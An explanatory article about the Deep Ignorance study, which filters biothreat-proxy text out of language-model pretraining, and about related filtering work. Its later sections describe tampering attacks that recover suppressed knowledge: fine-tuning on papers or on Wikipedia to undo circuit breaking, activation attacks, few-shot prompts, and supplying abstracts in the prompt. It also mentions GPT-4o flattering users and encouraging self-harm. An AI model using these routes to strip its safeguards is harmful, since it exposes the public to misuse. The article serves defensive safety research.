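# Deep Ignorance: a pretraining-scale AI safety experiment run outside the AI companies

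## Why the question needed models trained from scratch

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tests whether developers can make a language model safer by removing dangerous subject matter from its training text. Its ten authors worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit that researches, builds and releases language models; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks; and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on the same text without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject, and they still did worse than the ordinary model after up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related papers. The main limit is that filtering affects only the knowledge stored in the model. When the researchers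 put a relevant passage in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the ordinary one.

### How a language model learns

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict the next token. Tokens are the units the text is split into, each roughly the size of a short word or part of one. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. The training program feeds in passages, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment is called a step and usually covers a batch of passages. The model picks up facts through these adjustments. It can complete a sentence about the boiling point of water because text containing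 that fact shifted the weights towards the right completion, and the fact is not stored in a single place where an engineer could later delete it.

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses an enormous and largely unselective collection of documents. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. They followed this with a shorter stage of 50 billion tokens, in which good-quality and specialised material made up a larger share. They call this stage annealing, though researchers have since mostly called it midtraining. Commercial developers then fine-tune the model, continuing the same procedure on a comparatively small dataset to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. O'Brien and colleagues left out this step because they only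 wanted to ask their models single questions and didn't need a fluent chatbot.

Fine-tuning is also a way to attack a model. Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it on data they choose, with a tiny fraction of the original effort. The largest attack in the study used about 305 million tokens, or one for every 1,800 used to train each model.

### What changes when the weights are public

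The best-known commercial models are closed. Users send their text to the company's servers, where the weights are kept, so the company can screen inputs, block outputs, close accounts or replace the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and loses all of these controls over every downloaded copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues that shares five authors with the study, uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads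 a month at the time of the survey. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies keep working and people keep sharing them.

Monitoring fails for the same reason, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Users can also leave out any filters that the developer ships with the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, people share modified copies across jurisdictions, which makes it hard to find out who uses them and for what, and thousands of the text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. The researchers were still not persuaded that models should stay closed. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model directly and run it on private data, and EleutherAI has been releasing its own for years. It wanted a safeguard that would remain in the model after someone downloaded it.

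The need has grown since. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models ran six to twelve months behind closed ones. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the general index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), although Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open-weight models are also heavily used. In September 2026, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight.

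### Suppressing knowledge and never having it

Nearly all the safeguards in use in 2025 were applied after pretraining. Developers fine-tuned models to refuse certain requests, used "unlearning" methods meant to remove a capability, or used circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. These methods start with a model that already contains the knowledge, and much of it seems to remain afterward. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task revives them. If so, an attacker can recover the harmful knowledge with little training, because the model's weights already encode it.

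According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers in 2025 could undo existing defences within a few dozen to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In some cases, a user fine-tuning a model on harmless data could remove its safeguards by accident. Step counts from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the amount of text per step and the size of each adjustment vary, but the findings of several research groups broadly agreed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the figure of several hundred steps for the best unlearning methods, but it cites a 2025 paper led by Casper and adds no new measurement.

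The study's hypothesis is that a model that never learned hazardous information would be much harder to make dangerous. An attacker would need a computer and enough suitable documents to teach the model what it was missing. EleutherAI's article on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a would-be bomb-maker, who would get little help from a model that had learned nothing about bombs, even if it answered readily.

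The project's public statements differ on how well filtering resists tampering. In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong. EleutherAI reports that every model's score rose under attack, and that nobody on the project expected filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. It therefore claims that filtered models are tamper-resistant, but not that they are robust. A filtered model counts as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered one after tampering. The hope is that this will be enough against people who lack data.

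There were also reasons to expect less from filtering. Language models can draw general conclusions from scattered pieces of information, and Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from documents that pass a filter. A filtered model might in principle have reconstructed much of the missing subject from the ordinary biology left in its training data, or learned it quickly once an attacker supplied a few papers. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that those results concern tendencies, such as abusiveness, which require no precise information. Their own hypothesis covers only precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents.

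### Holding everything but the data fixed

Testing the idea on an existing model would have cost far less, but any capable model that a researcher can download has already been through pretraining. If researchers then try to erase a subject from it, they can't be sure the model is really ignorant of that subject.

Comparing finished models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of filtering either. OpenAI reported filtering the data for its gpt-oss models, and a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues found that filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues think this suggests that results may depend on how a developer implements the filter, but they cannot say more because the documentation for such models often omits how much data the developer removed. Models from different companies also differ in size, design, length of training and much else, so if one does worse on virology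 questions, the filter is only one of many possible explanations.

O'Brien and colleagues ruled out other explanations by training both the filtered and unfiltered models themselves. All the models use the architecture of EleutherAI's earlier Pythia 6.9B and the same training settings, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the filtered models went through theirs slightly more than once to reach that total. Otherwise, a lower score might only have reflected less training. With all of that equal, a gap between the unfiltered baseline and a filtered model has to come from the data. EleutherAI says explicitly that this design is what permits causal claims.

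The models' training data differed in more than the biothreat documents, though. The filters erred on the side of removing too much, so they also took out a good deal of harmless text, and the filtered models saw some of the remaining documents twice. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of applying a particular filter to a particular collection. Deep Ignorance also had to test the models on unrelated subjects, to make sure that what looked like ignorance of one field was not general weakness.

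### Why the authors used a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Biological weapons were the obvious subject in 2025. Anthropic had just tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as a high biological and chemical risk. By August 2026, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, developers had designated their frontier closed models "High" risk for biological misuse.

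An open experiment could hardly use real weapons knowledge, because the researchers would have to publish a list of what they had removed. Deep Ignorance instead used biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany the dangerous kind. The questions come from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test already widely used in unlearning research. One asks which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes into cells, works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Using proxy knowledge let the researchers release their models and code and describe the filters in detail, so outsiders could try to break the result. They withheld their filtered pretraining data as a precaution.

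WMDP-Bio is only a proxy for the real concern. It measures factual knowledge related to biological risk, and a person planning an attack would need other things from a model, such as help with practical laboratory work. The study can establish whether filtering removes a body of specialised facts and keeps it out, but any conclusion about the facts that matter most is an inference from that result.

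### Why nobody had published the experiment before

The idea of leaving dangerous text out of the training data was simple and not new. Several leading developers had mentioned doing some version of it, but O'Brien and colleagues write that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed, or how they judged the results. Open studies conducted at the same time used models with under two billion parameters. The study most similar to Deep Ignorance, by Lee and colleagues, used models with at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

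EleutherAI attributes the gap to secrecy at private companies and a lack of resources elsewhere. The companies had the computing power and expertise, but they gain nothing by describing their pretraining data to competitors, and they risk copyright lawsuits if they do. Academics and non-profits had no such reason for secrecy, but they lacked the money and engineering capacity that pretraining demands. Mistakes are also expensive, since a faulty filter may not be discovered until the end of a long run. EleutherAI thinks pretraining is becoming more feasible for outside groups as processors get cheaper and tools improve, and it wants more of them to take it up.

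EleutherAI has an interest in this argument because it does open pretraining research, and it offers no direct evidence of what companies were thinking. The secrecy, however, is easy to confirm. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla does describe one group that published weights, data and training code together, a public consortium in Switzerland working on public supercomputers. That is at least consistent with the claim that commercial incentives keep the data private.

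*Deep Ignorance* was independent of the AI companies in its choice of question, its control of the training data and its freedom to publish, but it also had public backing and was not the work of a university group on an ordinary research budget. None of the ten authors lists a commercial AI developer as an affiliation. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea, and O'Brien, also at EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining. Seven of the ten, including Casper, who led the work on rival safeguards and the attacks, list the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two of those seven also list Oxford. A cloud company donated some of the processors, and the team used models made by Meta and Anthropic as tools.

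## How the data were filtered and what the models failed to learn

The pretraining collection held about 410 million documents, too many for experts to read or for a large language model to grade at reasonable cost. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter in which a quick keyword search flagged documents and a slower classifier examined only those. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

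### From keyword list to classifier

WMDP-Bio comes with two sets of scientific papers, 24,453 that contain biothreat proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. The researchers gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and prompted it to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers then kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the proxy papers. This left 6,178 terms.

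The filter first searches each document for the listed terms. Documents with none or only one stay in the training data, as more than 90% did. The single-stage version of the filter removes every document with two or more. The two-stage version passes those documents to ModernBERT-Large, a small text-classifying model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 examples. The classifier scores each document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

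A classifier trained only on journal papers might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. So the researchers used a Llama model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, articles and exams, and added about 75,000 web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled. They also set the threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that even documents with low scores would be flagged.

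The Strong Filter used only the keyword list, and removed 8.42% of documents from pretraining and 9.36% from annealing, the last eleventh of training. The Weak Filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers replaced those with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly steady.

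The names of the released models are confusing. EleutherAI's model list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes "deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter". That model's pretraining and annealing data both went through the two-stage filter, and it is not the paper's Weak Filter. Anyone who wants to check the paper's main results needs "deep-ignorance-strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal".

### What the filter caught and what it wasted

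On labelled documents held back for testing, the keyword list flagged about 98% of those with proxy knowledge (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that contained such knowledge, was 58% when the test consisted of WMDP papers and 44% when the researchers added labelled web documents. The list therefore missed very little but threw out a great deal of harmless text. The researchers preferred this balance because a document that the filter misses can teach the model the fact they are trying to withhold. After seeing how little filtering harmed the models, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much.

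Precision on the real training data was probably lower still, because proxy documents made up more than a third of the larger test set and must be far rarer on the web. The project also trained an "extra weak" variant with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5. This filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the list had flagged. If the classifier is roughly right, most of what the Strong Filter deleted was harmless.

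The filter's recall may also be lower on the actual training data than the reported figure, because the test documents were largely the same kind of text as the papers that supplied the keywords. A page covering the same ground in plainer words could get through more easily. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They inferred that recall was high enough from how badly the filtered models did on the knowledge test.

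### Why the raw test misled

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. When they gave three other language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score of at least one of them, Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly ends before the test came out.

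A model can therefore do fairly well on the raw test with good exam technique and little knowledge of biology. On the full set, the unfiltered baseline scored 52.79% and the Weak Filter model 41.16%. Those scores alone would suggest that the filtered model still had quite a lot of biological knowledge. But the Weak Filter model scored 56.79% on the 405 items that all three of the other models had answered correctly without seeing the question.

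The researchers made two corrected versions. For the first, they dropped those 405 questions, leaving a multiple-choice set of 868. The second is a fill-in, or cloze, set of 1,076 questions, in which the options never appear together. They attached each option to the question separately, calculated the probability the model assigned to that text, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the answer. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

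The corrected multiple-choice set still contains shortcuts, because it keeps questions that only one or two of the three models could guess. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 would get about 34% of the 868 questions right without reading them.

### How much knowledge was missing

The raw percentages understate the effect of filtering, because random guessing alone scores 25%. A fairer measure is the share of the baseline's above-chance score that filtering removed. On multiple choice, the baseline scored 17.97 points above chance and the Weak Filter model scored 8.99 points above, so filtering removed half. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

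| Model | Documents removed (pretraining / annealing) | Multiple choice | Cloze | Above-chance score removed (multiple choice / cloze) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 42.97% | 36.34% | – | 44.92% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.94% / 2.02% | 38.02% | 29.37% | 28% / 61% | 44.13% |
| Weak Filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 50% / 84% | 44.82% |
| Strong Filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 42% / all | 43.21% |

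EleutherAI's article on the project describes the best filtered models as "near-random chance" on WMDP-Bio, which is accurate for the cloze questions but not for the multiple-choice ones. Random guessing on the 1,076 cloze questions would score between about 22% and 28% nineteen times in twenty, and both main filtered models fall in that range. The range is much the same for multiple choice, but there the models scored 34% and 35%. In its main results, Deep Ignorance claims chance-level performance only for cloze questions, but an appendix makes the same broad claim as the article.

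The filtered models' remaining multiple-choice performance may partly reflect exam technique. EleutherAI also published the models' scores from before annealing, a training stage that included a large set of instruction-following examples with many multiple-choice questions. During annealing, the baseline gained 4.7 points on multiple choice and almost nothing on cloze. The Strong Filter model gained about two points on multiple choice, while its cloze score fell slightly. If the models had learned much more biology during annealing, both scores should have risen. The true extent of the filtered models' ignorance probably lies between what the two measures suggest. The cloze result has limits too, because even the baseline scored only 11 points above chance.

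The filtered models could have scored lower only because the filter had removed some exam questions, giving them less practice. To test this, the researchers trained the baseline and the Weak Filter model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which they had first filtered with the keyword list. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

The extra-weak filter removed less than 1% of pretraining documents but cut the above-chance part of the cloze score by about three-fifths. Much of the relevant knowledge seems to be in a small, fairly recognisable group of documents, and the large loss of harmless text comes from removing the rest.

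Filtering did not consistently beat circuit breaking on these tests. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking scored lower than either filtered model on multiple choice (29.49%) but higher on the cloze test (29.09%). The case for filtering depends on how well each safeguard holds up when someone tries to undo it.

### The cost to everything else

O'Brien and colleagues used four standard tests to check the models for general weakness. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

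The Weak Filter model scored within half a point of the baseline on MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag. The Strong Filter model scored 1.7 points below the baseline on MMLU and 0.7 below on PIQA, but equal or slightly higher on HellaSwag and a fourth test. Averaged over all four tests, the baseline scored 56.05%, the Weak Filter model 57.88% and the Strong Filter model 55.53%.

The Weak Filter's lead over the baseline is not good evidence that filtering improved the model. Without LAMBADA, where the Weak Filter model scored 54.05% against the baseline's 47.08%, the two averages are almost identical. LAMBADA scores varied a lot in this project for reasons unrelated to filtering, and the baseline had scored 63% on it before annealing. EleutherAI released one model for each filter setting, so it is hard to tell whether the Strong Filter's small loss on MMLU would recur in a second training run. O'Brien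 and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have had effects that broad, standard benchmarks like these don't detect.

### Other attempts to filter text

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each), which removed about a third of the unfiltered model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics or harmless science. The effect is smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differed. Anthropic does not report correcting for guessable questions, and its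 unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, which limited how far filtering could lower the score.

Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of detecting harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what to flag, was the most accurate on their artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the prompted model as a second check. The combination slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. They suspected that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. The same doubt applies to the 98% recall of EleutherAI's keyword list.

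O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, welcomed Anthropic's result but found it hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results". He did not name a paper, but he probably meant *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). It describes how OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose data had not been cut in the same way. The two models had similar general abilities, and after OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology too.

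The conflict looks smaller given how the two studies differed. Halving a dataset still leaves many examples of most topics in it, whereas the EleutherAI filters tried to remove every relevant document. OpenAI also compared two separately developed models, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. Its biology tests included tasks such as troubleshooting experiments, which depend on reasoning and practical judgement as well as recall. Wallace and colleagues concluded only that filtering had produced no easy wins. Their result is a good reason to doubt that mild filtering does much, but it is weaker evidence about thorough filtering.

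Both O'Brien and EleutherAI wanted to know how the effect changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026) gave the first substantial answer in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as the unwanted subject and models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text and calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. Removing whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, left the largest model only as good as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Removing just the medical words and phrases, and keeping the rest of each document, left it only as good as one trained with less than 1/7,000. Both gaps grew with model size.

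This is encouraging for filtering, but larger filtered models still got better at medical text, only more slowly than unfiltered ones, so a big enough filtered model could know more than a small unfiltered one. The largest model was also only about a quarter of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were themselves small. *DETER* (2026), which compares filtering with training a model against medical text during pretraining, tests models only up to about one billion parameters and warns that its trends may not extend to hazardous knowledge or larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the scaling question in models of protein sequences.

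Evidence from the largest models comes mainly from their developers. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had filtered hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, O'Brien wrote that the results on the company's private benchmarks seemed "pretty weak".

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

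O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies but not of knowledge. A model can pick up an abusive or compliant manner from all sorts of text, but it can learn a specific finding in virology only from the few documents that report it. If filtering removes those documents, the model should have no knowledge of the finding for an attacker to bring out.

To test the first half of this hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one unfiltered. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to corrupt by filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis, but it is far from a controlled comparison with the biology experiment. The models were smaller, came from another team and had been trained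 to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against extending the result to large models.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model whose pretraining data contained no medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. They think this is because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Filtering out toxic text doesn't create the same cue, because most of the words in it also appear in the harmless text that remains.

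In the same experiment, the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So the kind of filtering used in *Deep Ignorance* may make a model harder to train to refuse properly, even when the filter targets knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because they did not give their filtered models refusal training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

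### Could a model work out what it was never taught?

A reader who replied to O'Brien's announcement of the study raised a different objection, that a model could reconstruct the missing subject from the rest of its training data. A model trained without text about bombs still learns physics and chemistry, and someone could ask it for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly, without using the word "bomb". News stories, fiction and other ordinary text also contain traces of the subject. The reader argued that the only sure way to prevent reconstruction would be to remove the general science too or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

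Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in documents that were otherwise in English. This is some precedent for models learning a subject from traces that leak through a filter. The objection, however, is about a perfect filter, where the model has to infer the missing facts from other things it knows.

*Deep Ignorance* gives a partial answer. The filtered models kept a good deal of ordinary science but did no better than chance on cloze questions, so at this size they did not fill in the gaps by themselves. But many WMDP-Bio questions are about what a particular experiment found, which even a very good biologist often cannot deduce from general principles. A method for achieving some result may be easier to work out, because several methods may work and the person asking needs only one.

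The study also doesn't establish whether a much more capable model could rebuild the missing knowledge by reasoning. Its models were small, had no training in working through problems, and answered exam questions directly. Later models routinely spend thousands of words on a problem, trying an approach and correcting it. Casper and colleagues ask how much innocuous data a model would need to rebuild the knowledge, how good that data would have to be, and how the answer changes with scale.

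## Whether the ignorance survived tampering

A filtered model's low score is of little use if anyone who downloads the model can quickly raise it. O'Brien and colleagues required only that a tampered model score below the unfiltered baseline. They set no fixed score as the limit, so a model could relearn a good deal of biology and still pass.

### The rival safeguards

To compare filtering with existing methods, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline. Each layer of a language model turns the previous layer's output into new numbers, called activations. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights at several layers and trains them to keep the activations the same on harmless text, but to point them in a direction unrelated to the original one on harmful text. The facts may still be in the original weights, but the scrambled activations stop the model from using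 them.

The researchers also tested a version with latent adversarial training. In this method, an automatic search repeatedly alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and training adjusts the weights to suppress that knowledge despite the alterations.

Circuit breaking was a strong baseline because an earlier comparison by Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant method available. The researchers left out TAR, another tamper-resistance method, because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged models' general abilities.

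### Fine-tuning on relevant and unrelated text

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP-Bio papers that contain biothreat proxy knowledge, for a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The researchers averaged the results of four runs. The papers suited the attacker unusually well because they include the ones the test's creators used to write the questions.

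The filtered models improved but stayed "well below the no-filtering baseline", as O'Brien wrote when he announced the study. They also held up better than the models protected by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards. The longest earlier attack they surveyed ran for 3,000 steps on 1,000 examples, while theirs used 80,000 examples. They acknowledge that a better attack might have recovered more.

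The researchers then repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions did not change. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the models specialised virology that fast, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along. This is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that filtering prevents a model from learning.

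A malicious user could therefore disable circuit breaking without finding any specialist data. Filtering closes off that route.

### Attacks on activations and prompts

Another attack changed the model's activations while it was running and left its weights alone. The researchers searched for a change that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it during the test. Filtering resisted this attack best on cloze questions. On multiple-choice questions, the attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better. This was the only tampering test in which filtering was not the strongest single defence.

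Thirty-two questions can't supply the answers to hundreds of others, so the attack must have drawn on something already in the models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it brought out general techniques for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain why the attack failed on the cloze test. It could also have brought out traces of knowledge too weak to affect the cloze scores. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

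Two other attacks changed only the prompt. One put 16 solved questions before the real one, and circuit breaking resisted it better than filtering did. The other added text found by automatic search, and filtering resisted it better on average. Models with both safeguards resisted the solved-question and activation attacks better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests.

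### When the prompt contains the answer

A more basic weakness of filtering was that models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided but that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because filtering had not affected their ability to read. Circuit breaking did affect that ability, and models with that safeguard often failed to pick out an answer stated in the prompt.

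The test is easy by design, since the model only has to find a fact in a short passage. It shows that a filtered model connected to a search engine can still use facts from the pages it finds. It does not show that the model could plan a laboratory project from a stack of papers, which would require combining information from many of them and noticing what they leave out.

This could be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only.

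Filtering combined with circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology papers and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt. No defence they tested withstood this combined attack, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstract supplied the facts that filtering had withheld. This is a serious limitation, because someone who has downloaded a model can use both methods at once.

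### Adding false biology

Adding false information to a model's training data might help more than removing true information. Anthropic researchers had shown on a small scale that training on made-up documents can change what a model believes. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two corrupted versions of the biology papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other altered the papers drastically and filled them with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the data for the last stage of a filtered model's training.

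Adding training on false biology to the filtering didn't work, and it often raised the score on biothreat questions. The resulting models were slightly slower to improve on multiple choice during fine-tuning attacks, but on other tests they did no better than models with filtering alone, and sometimes worse.

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that the documents may have made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. The second is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. If the first explanation is right, a model can score higher on the test without learning anything true.

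### How much protection this buys

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good data. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

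The $200,000 figure only weakly supports that estimate. It covers the test questions as well as the documents, and subjects other than biology. An attacker needs only the documents, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Only the first person to assemble the collection has to pay for it, and that person can then share it or publish a model already trained on it.

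The argument is stronger for dangerous knowledge, some of which is not in public papers. An attacker would need expertise to recognise and assemble it, and someone with that expertise might need the model less. But O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how the effort of building such a collection relates to the damage it does, and they left that question to later work.

### The same safeguard in protein models

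In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a direct test of filtering in a field where the data are easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters, and the models learn to predict hidden letters. The researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full collection of proteins and some on a collection without viral proteins.

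The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting the sequences of viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. In the larger models, filtering also reduced the ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins. But when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins, the models caught up with the unfiltered ones on both tasks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, full recovery on sequence prediction cost between $47 and $79 in computing, and recovery on mutations cost less. The institute (AISI) summarises the result on its blog as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

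This is a worse outcome than in *Deep Ignorance*, where no attack by fine-tuning alone brought a filtered model level with the baseline. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **Data.** Public databases hold most of the relevant protein sequences. The protein study left out the cost of finding and preparing them, which its authors consider reasonable for proteins but perhaps not for other kinds of data.
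- **Length of the attack.** The protein models needed up to 1.4 billion tokens to recover, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. A longer attack might have closed the gap in *Deep Ignorance* too, but the researchers had already gone through their papers twice, so an attacker might have needed more papers as well as more computing.
- **What the models had to learn.** A protein model can learn patterns that many related sequences share, whereas many WMDP-Bio questions depend on isolated facts.

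Model size may contribute to the difference but probably doesn't fully explain it. Recovery took at least three times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, and according to the study, the computation required could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The study included only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend is uncertain.

The protein study also states that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, which goes beyond the evidence. The estimate is based on one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, which cost roughly $50, and those runs left the filtered models below the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that the attack was cheap, but the estimate doesn't show that it succeeded.

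The two studies largely agree on the importance of data. Training the protein models on some families of viruses did not make them good at others, so an attacker would need sequences from the right family. The protein study presents this as support for controlling access to dangerous data. Filtering would then work for about as long as the removed material stayed hard to get.

Earlier work on biological models had also suggested that fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Other researchers had recovered some virus-related abilities in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, but they could not tell how much of the loss they had reversed because the model had no unfiltered counterpart. The protein study solved that problem by training both filtered and unfiltered versions, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

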